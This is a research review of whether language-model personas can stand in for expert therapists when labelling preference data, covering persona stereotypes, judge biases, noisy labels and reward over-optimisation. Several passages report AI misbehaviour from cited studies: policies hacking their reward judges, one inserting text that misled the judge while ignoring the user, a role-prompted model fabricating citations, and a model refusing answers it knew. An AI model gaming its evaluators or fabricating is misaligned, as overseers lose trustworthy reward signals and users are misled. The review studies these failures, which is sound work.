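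*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested models for stereotypes by giving them 19 personas and 24 sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine, where a persona should make no difference. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average with the persona of a physically disabled person than with that of an able-bodied person, although when asked directly it answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability. Refusals to answer made up 58% of its errors with the disabled persona. Telling it not to make stereotypical assumptions had little effect.

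With ChatGPT-3.5, 80% of the personas did significantly worse than a plain "human" persona on at least one set of questions. With GPT-4 Turbo, 42% did. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because a persona counts as biased if it does significantly worse on any one of 24 sets, and some drops that large would occur by chance. The lower figure for GPT-4 Turbo suggests that better models make fewer such mistakes, but that model was released in November 2023, so the result is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The caricature results are also hard to update, because *Shachi* (2025) reproduced that test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is also an old model.

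### What demographic personas do to ratings

Asking a model to describe itself prompts it to talk about identity, whereas asking it to rate a text only requires a judgement. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open-weight models as raters of how polite, intimate or offensive a text is. They used 43,402 ratings from 971 people whose gender, age, race and education were known. For each text, they compared the distribution of a group's ratings with the probabilities the model gave to the five points on the scale. Their similarity score is 1 when the two match exactly, and it falls as more probability has to move, or move further along the scale, to make them match.

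Even without a persona, the models' ratings were already closer to those of white and college-educated people than to those of other groups. Adding a persona improved the match with human ratings for 10 of the 11 models that hadn't yet had instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. For instruction-tuned models, the kind the company would use, the average effect was close to zero but differed between groups. When these models rated offensiveness, telling them to answer as a Black person lowered their similarity to Black raters by 0.074, and the drop for Black women was 0.087. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from personas than smaller ones.

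Occhipinti and colleagues also report how far each persona shifted the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this shift is unrelated to the group, since almost any persona made the instruction-tuned models rate emails as more polite. Subtracting one persona's shift from another's removes the shared effect and leaves the difference the model predicts between the groups. The table compares these predicted differences with the real ones.

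| Difference in average rating | | Black minus white | Asian minus white | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | People | +0.070 | +0.015 | −0.003 |
| | Personas | +0.106 | +0.036 | +0.043 |
| Politeness | People | +0.029 | −0.026 | −0.004 |
| | Personas | −0.048 | −0.022 | −0.011 |
| Intimacy | People | +0.043 | −0.030 | +0.029 |
| | Personas | +0.047 | +0.018 | +0.014 |

On offensiveness, the personas exaggerated the difference between Black and white raters by about half and invented one between women and men, which is the opposite of homogenisation. On politeness, they reversed the difference between Black and white raters but were nearly right about Asian and white raters. They were also nearly right about Black and white raters on intimacy. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that prompting moves a model towards a stereotype rather than towards the group. This conclusion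 fits the offensiveness results best, while the other results look more like a mixture of good and bad guesses.

These differences are all small compared with one step on the five-point scale, which is 0.25. For preference pairs, a shift matters only if the persona raises one reply's score more than the other's, and these averages can't show whether it does.

*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets that keep each rater's labels on tasks where raters often disagree. (Perspectivism is the view that such disagreement is information worth keeping.) In one, three Muslims or immigrants and three researchers with a Western background had labelled tweets about Brexit as hateful or not. In the other, eight gender-studies experts had labelled abuse in conversations with chatbots. Llama 2 13B then labelled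 the same texts using personas based on the raters' demographic details.

The people's agreement with one another, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.35 for the tweets and 0.65 for the conversations. The personas' agreement reached 0.81 and 0.91 at the lowest temperature. The personas agreed with one another too much, and they also matched the wrong people. Seven of the eight gender-studies experts were closest to one persona, a white British woman called Olivia, and the eighth was closest to another white woman from the UK. No expert was closest to any of the other six personas. On the tweets, the persona of a Muslim migrant made judgements similar to those of two of the Western researchers.

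The second dataset is useful because its raters were experts, but Sarumi and colleagues didn't know which expert each persona should match, and their model was small and old. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar mismatch on other tasks, where the persona that best predicted a group's answers did not always belong to that group.

### What a professional title adds

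A professional persona carries its own assumptions, and these may depend on the model. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) notes that the stereotypes a model expresses consistently are specific to that model. If one model's "experienced family therapist" gives the same verdict every time, the consistency may only reflect that model's stereotype of family therapists.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, measured how a role changes a model's own answers. They took real requests in which users had assigned a role, such as a cardiologist or a data scientist, and made a second version of each without the role. Eight models answered both versions. An LLM judge then scored the answers from 1 to 5 against checklists that didn't mention the role. To see whether the results depended on the judge, they had four models score the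 same 200 pairs of answers, all written by Qwen3.5 397B. The table shows how much the role changed the scores.

| Quality | Qwen3.5 397B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, usable procedure | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
| Expert depth | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
| Domain correctness | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Non-fabrication | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.20 |

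All four judges found the answers more complete as procedures. They found little change in correctness and disagreed about its direction. Non-fabrication fell slightly. It measures whether an answer avoids specific claims that nothing in the conversation supports, such as invented statistics, but the judges didn't check whether those claims were true. In one case, a model without a role refused to write a medical case study that referred to images that didn't exist. When given the role of "medical researcher", it wrote one with unsupported citations and the signature of a hospital doctor.

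Roles also made the answers longer. Among the Qwen models, the fall in non-fabrication disappeared after Ji and colleagues adjusted for length, while the gains in procedure and depth shrank but remained. Apparently, the answers contained more unsupported claims because they were longer. In all eight models, roles lowered the share of answers that obeyed every formal instruction, such as a ban on commas, by 17 to 30 percentage points, and length did not explain this drop.

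These personas wrote answers but did not rate them. If a persona applies the same standards when it rates, it will favour replies that look like a professional's work, with ordered steps, technical terms and precise figures. Suppose there are two replies to the woman who can't sleep. One is a plain question about whether she has thought of harming herself, and the other contains the name of a screening questionnaire, a cut-off score and a citation to a study. A simulated therapist might choose the second even if the cut-off were invented. A real therapist might notice the error or think the reply too cold for someone in distress.

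The experiment with psychologists offers some support for this. When GPT-4 played a clinical psychologist, it agreed with the real psychologists slightly more about which reply was better overall, but apparently less about which was clearer. In judging clarity, it favoured detail. A professional title may therefore help with some judgements while strengthening a preference for detail that real experts don't share.

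Professional personas can also be useful before any expert is involved. In *Interviewing Silicon Experts*, Fang, Bazilinskyy and Martens (2026) wanted to work out the minimum that drivers must understand to use an automated car safely. They built 28 personas by combining seven disciplines with two attitudes to technology (optimistic or cautious) and two priorities (safety or innovation). They selected seven, including an accident investigator, and interviewed each once. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the personas' backstories and answered for all of them.

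The interviews produced 58 distinct items. All seven personas said that drivers must know who is legally responsible and in what conditions the system works. The product manager stressed software updates, and only the inclusive designer asked whether drivers could perceive the car's warnings. These differences are sensible, but an outsider would also expect them. Fang and colleagues say they did not aim to stereotype professions, yet they chose profiles that seemed plausible, such as a cautious, safety-focused human-factors specialist and an innovation-minded product manager. They didn't interview real experts for comparison, so the results can't show whether real product managers would also have raised accessibility.

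Fang and colleagues present the method only as preparation for work with human experts, who would then rate and correct the items. A stereotype does little harm at that stage, because an expert can cross out a bad item or add a missing one. The counselling company, however, wants to use its simulated labels without a therapist checking each one.

### Can an expert's own judgements displace the stereotype?

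A model may use stereotypes to fill gaps in what it knows about a person, in which case a developer can replace them by supplying the missing information. If the company shows the model three cases in which its CBT therapist rejected a reply that included an exercise, the model has evidence that she doesn't always want one. Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's past labels, or their values, predicted their judgements better than their demographics did. PersonaJudge's fidelity also fell when its developers replaced an annotator's examples with someone else's.

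A model given information about an individual may still guess what it wasn't told. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models received only a person's answers to a personality test and wrote a full persona from them. They added a gender, religion and political outlook, which varied by model. GPT-4o made 29% of its personas nonbinary, a small Llama model made 43% of its personas conservative, and no model produced a Muslim or Jewish persona. A model that sees a therapist's choices may similarly guess what type of therapist she is, then rely on its idea of that type when her examples don't settle a case.

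The closest evidence from professionals is Lin and colleagues' experiment on business proposals. Including a few of an expert's own scores in the prompt made the model more accurate, but they did not test whether the remaining errors followed a professional stereotype. The model may have learned only how generously each expert scores.

The company could test the idea more directly. First, it could have the model judge 100 new pairs as "an experienced CBT therapist", with no examples, and find the pairs (say, 36) where this generic persona disagrees with the real therapist. It could then add her examples and count how many of the 36 the model now gets right, and how many of the other 64 it now gets wrong. Finally, it could repeat the test with the same number of examples from another CBT therapist. If those worked equally well, the model would have learned something about judging counselling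 replies, or about CBT therapists, but nothing about her in particular.

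## What does training do with a persona's errors?

Suppose the simulated therapist wrongly prefers reply B, the seven sleep tips, to reply A, the question about self-harm, for the sleepless user. Training on that label raises B's score and lowers A's, with an adjustment proportional to 1 minus the label's predicted probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is 73% that A is preferred and 27% that B is. The adjustment from the wrong label is therefore 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, times as large as the one from the right label would be.

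The reward model uses the same weights for every reply, so adjusting them to fit a wrong label also changes the scores of other replies. The model may start to give higher scores to lists, practical advice or long replies in general. Training on similar pairs corrects this if most of their labels are right. If those labels repeat the mistake, lists keep an advantage, and the policy learns to write more of them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes the same process, in which reward models tend to memorise the patterns in wrong labels and policy training then amplifies them.

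### Two simulated therapists with 80% agreement

Random errors rarely repeat one another. Suppose the real therapist would choose A over B with probability p, and a noisy simulated therapist copies her choice but flips it with probability ε, whatever the case. A label for A can arise because she prefers A and no flip occurs, or because she prefers B and one does:

p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

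With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the labels favour A 68% of the time. The reward model still ranks A above B, but the gap between their scores shrinks from ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

so A stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. At exactly one half, the labels contain no information.

A developer who knows ε can undo the shrinkage. Writing L(A) for the training penalty when the label says A and L(B) for the penalty when it says B, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this corrected penalty for a pair labelled A:

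[(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the penalty on clean labels. The guide applies it to a method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs, but the algebra is the same for a reward model. Collecting more labels also works, but on pairs like this one, the counselling company would need nearly four times as many noisy labels as clean ones to be as confident of the order.

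Now suppose another simulated therapist always prefers the longer reply. The real therapist prefers the longer reply in 24,000 of the company's 30,000 pairs and the shorter one in 6,000.

| Labels that match the real therapist | Noisy simulation | Length-biased simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where she prefers the longer reply (24,000) | 19,200 | 24,000 |
| Pairs where she prefers the shorter reply (6,000) | 4,800 | 0 |
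| All pairs (30,000) | 24,000 (80%) | 24,000 (80%) |

When the shorter reply is better, the noisy labels still mark it as better four times out of five, so the reward model can learn what those cases have in common, such as a client in acute distress. The length-biased labels always mark the longer reply as better, so a reward model can fit all 30,000 of them perfectly by learning that longer is better. Increasing the number of labels to 300,000 would only add evidence for the same rule.

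Fidelity is 80% in both cases, so an agreement rate alone can't show that a simulated expert is fit to train on. Cohen's kappa is also the same for both simulations, 0.60, if the company shuffles the order of the replies and records each choice as "first" or "second". If it instead records each choice as "longer" or "shorter", kappa is 0.49 for the noisy simulation and 0 for the length-biased one. The company therefore has to guess which features might mislead its simulated therapists and measure agreement separately on each kind of case.

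Even a slight bias can affect training if it recurs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns how human raters' condition affects their judgements, works through an example in which a preference shifts from 0.50 to 0.53. If the shift recurs across a class of prompts, the favoured kind of reply gains a consistent advantage in the reward model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when an LLM judge wrongly rejects correct answers, only the rejections that follow a pattern carry over into the trained model. The model ended up refusing to give answers it knew because the judge had rejected answers of that kind. A simulated therapist that objects to any mention of medication could similarly produce an assistant that won't discuss it.

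### How random are real errors?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect of randomly flipping labels in a public collection of human preference pairs, using reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when 16% of the labels were flipped with the smaller model, and 33% with the larger. The formula above predicts a halving at 22 to 25% for values of p between 0.5 and 0.8, so it is roughly right. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check would probably miss.

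But the random flips had a systematic effect too. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were wrong. The reward model apparently relied on length because it had little else to learn from.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Flipping 30% of the labels reversed 40% of the smaller model's preferences when Wu chose the pairs with the smallest score gaps, and 23% when Wu chose those with the largest. A simulated therapist's mistakes probably cluster on pairs with small gaps, where the real therapist also hesitates, so the formula for random flips likely understates the harm from those mistakes.

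The company might not have 80% agreement to begin with. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers adjusted until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects. On the full set of 54 projects, it matched them 51.9% of the time. A company that keeps revising a persona until it does well on the same 50 held-back pairs could overestimate the persona's agreement in the same way.

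### Length, position and self-preference

Researchers have known for years that LLM judges favour long answers. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), Saito, Wataoka and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of conversations that people had already compared. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had preferred the longer conversation, but much less often when they had preferred the shorter one. People in this dataset also tended to prefer longer replies, so GPT-4's error was to favour length more strongly than they did.

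More recent judges still favor longer replies, though by less than the early results might suggest. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human raters on 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages. On average, the models chose the longer reply 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. On overall quality, models and people chose the longer reply at almost the same rate when the two replies were of similar length, but when one was at least twice as long as the other, the models chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. The company's therapist may well have to choose between replies that differ this much in length, such as one plain question and a page of advice.

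Position bias, a preference for whichever reply comes first or second, is easier to deal with. Averaged over the twelve models, the models picked whichever reply came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. Small models accounted for most of this, and the preference nearly disappeared in the strongest ones. If the company shuffles the replies, their position is unrelated to their content, so the resulting errors behave much like random flips. Judging each pair in both orders removes most of the remaining effect. Neither measure helps with length bias, because changing a reply's position doesn't change its length.

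Judges also tend to prefer text like their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a professional persona. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Under the instruction "You are an expert US physician," each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. The study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer, so a model wouldn't look biased just because it wrote better answers.

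All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, with a range from 0.32 for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher rank, but no doctors ranked the answers for comparison. The professional title didn't remove self-preference, and Ansari and colleagues report no test without the physician role that could show whether the title reduced it.

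Saito and colleagues argue that self-preference matters little in training because both replies in a pair usually come from the same model. That holds if the judge prefers a model's name or identity. But self-preference weakened slightly when Ansari and colleagues revealed the names to their judges, which suggests that the judges respond to style or ways of reasoning. Two replies from the same model can still differ in how closely they resemble the judge's writing. Over thousands of comparisons, the counselling assistant could drift towards the style of the model that plays the therapist.

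Asking a simulated therapist to explain its choices is unlikely to expose these errors. In Mikhailov and colleagues' experiment, human readers checked a sample of the judge's explanations for its wrong verdicts. They found that 87% supported the wrong choice and 2% supported the right one. A clinician who read such explanations without the replies would not notice the errors.

### When a higher score means a worse reply

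A reply's score depends partly on its real quality and partly on the reward model's error, so choosing the highest-scoring reply selects for both. Early in training, bad replies are common and the policy can improve its score by avoiding them. Later, the remaining differences in score increasingly reflect error, so further training can raise the score while the replies get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

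Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then selected or trained replies to score well on the smaller models. The large model could score any reply, so they could follow its opinion throughout. When they picked the best of many replies, the large model's score followed the curve

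R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the original policy, and α and β are constants estimated from the data. The score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the smaller model's score keeps rising.

Wu's experiment with flipped labels shows an extreme case. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 replies and had reward models pick the best. When half of the training labels were flipped, the reward model picked replies that the model trained on clean labels scored no higher than random ones. The corrupted model's own scores still rose steadily as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen constant progress.

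The case closest to counselling is a companion chatbot in *Echo-N1*. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted it to sound human, so they trained two judges to tell human messages from machine-written ones. One judge saw only the message, and the other also saw the conversation before it.

| Accuracy | Message only | Message and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test cases | 90.8% | 89.5% |
| Replies that had fooled earlier judges | 90.6% | 31.3% |

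The message-only judge had the better figures, but in training it led the policy to write natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation. Only the judge with access to the conversation was usable. The tests measured how well each judge recognised human style, and the message-only judge could not detect when a reply didn't fit what the user had said.

Echo-N1 also needed a reward model for empathy. One candidate gave each reply a single score and chose the right reply in 98.0% of test pairs, while a smaller model that wrote out its reasoning before comparing two replies was right in 93.3%. The more accurate model rewarded length so strongly that the policy's replies soon grew to the maximum length the system allowed. Zhang and colleagues traced this to their training pairs, in which the preferred replies were usually the longer ones. These pairs closely resemble the company's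 length-biased labels, except that the longer replies often were better. Scoring each reply against a good reference reply delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to 4,000, but didn't prevent it.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with LLM judges. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which supplied the labels and served as the standard. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached the maximum score from their own judge while the large model's ratings of them kept falling. Bigger judges only delayed the decline.

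Two of the judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with the large model almost equally well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect) of about 0.86. Only the judge that had learned from the large model's written reasoning as well as its scores produced policies that the large model scored highly. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 replies from one of these policies, they found that it consistently avoided the user's request and added text that misled the judge about the reply's quality. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, so a company that trains against one language model and checks the result with another could easily miss this kind of failure.

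Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation for why a judge's overall accuracy predicts so little. Training reinforces a bad kind of reply only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it, so they multiply the two rates. Suppose a simulated therapist wrongly approves 90% of replies that cite an invented statistic and 30% of needlessly long lists. If the policy invents a statistic in 1 of every 1,000 replies and writes such a list in 200, training will reward about one invented statistic and 60 lists. The judge's leniency toward long lists therefore affects training more at first, even though its leniency toward invented statistics is the more serious flaw.

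In all 12 of Lyu and colleagues' main experiments in which a policy exploited a judge, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The judges' error rates alone predicted the right flaw in six. The researchers also compared two judges with accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3%. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run. The experiments used small models on mathematics problems, and the researchers had deliberately taught the policies to produce some bad answers, so the method may not predict failures as well for counselling replies. Still, the company could count how often its current assistant writes each kind of reply that the simulated therapist misjudges. It would need to count again as the assistant changed, because the product predicts only which flaw will be exploited first.

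### Scoring replies during training

The company could also leave out the preference dataset and have the simulated therapist score each reply as the policy writes it. This avoids relying on a reward model trained on old replies to extrapolate to the new ones that the policy writes later. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an advantage of using a language model's rewards directly.

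The disadvantage of live scoring is that the policy trains directly on the simulated therapist's errors. The policy can produce more and more of the replies that the therapist misjudges, so an error rate measured at the start of training is a poor predictor of the rate at the end. In a fixed dataset, the number of wrong labels stays the same, and the company can inspect them before training.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows how much a judge's error rate can rise during training. Wang trained small models to solve school mathematics problems, using rewards from language models that didn't have the correct answers. One judge initially accepted 27% of a model's wrong answers. Later in training it accepted 86%, although the judge's weights hadn't changed. On a separate set of problems, the share of answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were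 correct fell from 33% to 25%.

Training on the correct answers instead raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the training method alone doesn't explain its lack of lasting improvement under the judges. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even with correct answers. Stronger judges worked better. Late in training, the largest Qwen judge still accepted about half of the wrong answers, but accuracy stayed level instead of falling. One answer it accepted was right at every step except the final addition, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

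*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with larger models. The accuracy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy trained on rewards from the weaker Flash Lite peaked at 72.6%, then declined as the reward continued to rise. Adding a critic that argued against each solution raised the peak to 74.7% and kept accuracy near it for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. But without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long objections, another form of length bias.

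These researchers could see when accuracy began to fall because they could check the model's answers to maths problems against known solutions. The company has no such solutions for counselling, and the reward can keep rising after the quality of the counselling has peaked. It would need fresh judgements from its real therapists to know when to stop training.

Live scoring also takes more computing power. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run their reasoning judges as to train the policy. Comparing every pair of replies, instead of scoring each one separately, made training take about six times as long. A persona built from preference pairs is designed for such comparisons, and including many worked examples in a persona makes every prompt longer. Labelling a new batch of replies after each round of training would take less computing power and still keep the data up to date.

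### Do panels help when the errors are shared?

If one simulated therapist is unreliable, the company might average the scores of twenty. Suppose the i-th one gives a reply the score

s_i = q + b + e_i

where q is the reply's real quality, b is an error that all twenty share, such as extra credit for length, and e_i is an individual error. The panel's average is q + b plus the average of the individual errors. If those errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, averaging reduces it to 1/√20, or about 0.22. If long replies get 0.5 points too much from everyone, they still get 0.5 points too much from the panel. The policy then has a less noisy reward for writing long replies than any single simulated therapist would give it.

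Personas that share a model often share errors, so twenty of them can be little more useful than one. Disagreement within the panel can't reveal a shared error because, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains, such an error moves the average without making the members differ. A cautious rule, such as using the panel's lowest score, would lower the reward for a reply that only some members overrate, but not for one that they all overrate.

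In Mikhailov and colleagues' experiment, the five best judges agreed with one another more than with people (a kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28). In 8.9% of comparisons, all five disagreed with the human rater and gave the same verdict. Their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* reports the same problem in training, where a jury of judges preserved a doubt that its members shared. It also cites earlier work in which groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. A panel therefore helps only with errors that its members make independently.

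A direct correction is more promising for a known bias such as length. Zhong and colleagues list length-controlled rewards as one remedy, and the company could also include more pairs in which its real therapists preferred the shorter reply. But it is hard to decide how much to correct. Saito and colleagues found that the relation between length and GPT-4's preference varied by prompt, so one fixed penalty would be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. The woman who has barely slept may need a single question, while someone asking how to prepare for a first family therapy session may need several paragraphs.

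## Do systems trained on simulated feedback satisfy real people?

A simulated therapist can agree with the real one on most held-back pairs and still train a poor assistant, so someone has to judge the assistant itself. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *AlpacaFarm*. They built 13 simulated annotators by prompting several commercial language models in different ways, so that researchers could compare training methods without paying crowdworkers. None of the 13 stood for a particular person. The team also reversed 25% of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

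Before the reversals, the simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and another crowdworker did so 66% of the time. The formula for random flips puts the simulated annotators' agreement after the reversals at about 57.5%. A thousand simulated labels cost $6 to $12, compared with $300 for human ones.

Dubois and colleagues used the labels to train a small Llama model. Crowdworkers then compared its answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time.

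| Source of the training labels | Comparisons won, according to crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| No preference training | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators, with random reversals | 43% |

Crowdworkers saw no improvement from training on the labels designed to be most like people's. But when the simulated annotators judged, the win rate rose from 37% before training to 47% after it, so a developer who trusted them would have reported a gain.

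The simulation was better at comparing methods, which was its intended purpose. It ranked the models in almost the same order as the human experiment did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the models that Dubois and colleagues hadn't trained. It also reproduced the over-optimisation they saw with human labels, whereas the win rate never fell with the single GPT-4 prompt. But GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the verdicts in that comparison, so it could not have shown a decline that only people would notice.

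Dubois and colleagues conclude that a more faithful simulator trains a worse model. This conclusion applies to how faithfully the simulator reproduces the inconsistency of human feedback. Reproducing it is useful for trying out a training method but harmful when training the real assistant.

### When a language model is the judge

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of costs, in *Human or Synthetic?*. They compared human and synthetic preference data at equal budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, and added a $13,000 budget for human data only. They trained three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts.

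A small Llama-based model wrote the synthetic conversations and posts, using a different persona description each time. It then wrote two replies to each conversation or two summaries of each post. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, compared each pair 32 times in random order, and its majority verdict became the label. The personas varied what the simulated users wrote about, but the judge had no persona. A synthetic pair cost about one cent for conversation and two cents for summaries, and Banerjee and colleagues put the price of a human label at $1.30. For $400, a developer could buy about 39,000 synthetic conversation pairs or 307 human-labeled ones.

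Each base model first learned to imitate the preferred answers and then trained directly on the preferences. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, evaluated the trained models' answers to 2,048 test prompts against reference answers.

Synthetic data gave close to its best results at $200 to $400. Spending $1,000 added little and sometimes made results worse, as when Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%. Human labels from HelpSteer3, a public dataset, hardly improved the models at any budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, which paid for 10,000 labels, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

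On summaries, training on human data never worked as well as training on synthetic data. Llama won 72% of comparisons after training on synthetic data and 59% after training on $13,000 worth of human data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human labels, and it needed about 6,000 labels to return to its starting level.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried splitting $13,000 between human labels and synthetic pairs, with 95 to 99% going to the human labels. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that the 95% split still bought about 64,000 for conversation, alongside 9,500 human ones. On average, no mixture beat the better of the two sources alone, and for Llama on summaries, the mixtures did worse than either source alone. They tested only the simplest way of combining the sources, in a single training run, and did not try methods that save expert judgements for a final stage.

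How useful this result is to the counselling company depends partly on how closely the judge, gpt-oss-20b, matches human judgment. Two of the researchers checked its choices against their own on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, and no outside users judged the trained models. A preference for long answers probably doesn't explain the advantage of synthetic data, since the models trained on it wrote shorter answers on average than those trained on human data.

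The human and synthetic datasets in the experiment also differed in their prompts and answers, not only in who labelled them. The models learned to imitate the preferred answers before they learned from the preferences, so part of the gap may come from the quality of the text. Training on one human dataset, which inferred preferences from votes on Reddit comments, made all three base models less helpful. Those voters were not judging an assistant. The company, by contrast, would have either a therapist or a persona label the same pairs of replies.

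The price of a human label would also be much higher. The $1.30 estimate comes from what an earlier project paid crowdworkers, and Banerjee and colleagues checked alternatives only between $1.00 and $1.60. At the rates Mercor advertises for clinicians, 10,000 five-minute comparisons would cost about $67,000 to $125,000. This strengthens the price advantage of synthetic labels, but the company would be paying clinicians to notice what other raters miss. If Qwen3 misses it as well, the best quality achievable with synthetic labels may be lower in counselling than in casual conversation, and a general-purpose judge might not detect the difference.

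### When personas supply both the labels and the test

The problem is worse when the final judge is the same simulation that supplied the training labels. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had a language model score 2,000 answers using 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. Ten LLM judges scored the same answers, each on one quality such as truthfulness or clarity. A small model then learned to predict the persona's score from the judges' scores. On answers it hadn't seen, it explained about 58% of the variation in the persona scores, compared with 50% for a simple average of the judges' scores.

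No person rated any of the answers, so the 58% measures agreement only with the personas. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and propose a check against human labels. The figure rose to almost 70% when the system predicted the average score of all 14 personas instead of the score of one chosen at random. An average is easier to predict because it smooths out the personas' disagreements, so the higher figure is not evidence that the system came closer to human preferences.

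Suppose the company tests its reward model on 1,000 new pairs labelled by the length-biased simulated therapist, which agrees with the real one on 800 of them. A reward model that has learned only that longer is better scores 100%, while one that matches the real therapist perfectly scores 80%, so the test ranks the worse model first. A reward model can't do well on new pairs by memorising old ones, but it can do well by learning a bias that the training and test labels share.

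Testing with a different language model helps if the two models make different mistakes, but the errors of leading models are often correlated.

### What ordinary users preferred

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much a circular test can miss. They simulated the user and had separate LLM judges score the assistant. In the company's case, this would mean simulating the client instead of the therapist. They trained several copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user.

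The simplest simulated user was a Qwen model told to play a user. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Suh and colleagues then tested each assistant with both kinds of simulated user. The table shows the LLM judges' scores out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Assistant before training | Trained with the role-played user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
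|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

When tested with the role-played user, both trained assistants appear to have improved by 20 points and to be equally good, and a difference between them appears only in the other test.

Next, 283 people used pairs of assistants to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, they chose the better of the two assistants' replies. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-played user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-played user 57.3% of the time.

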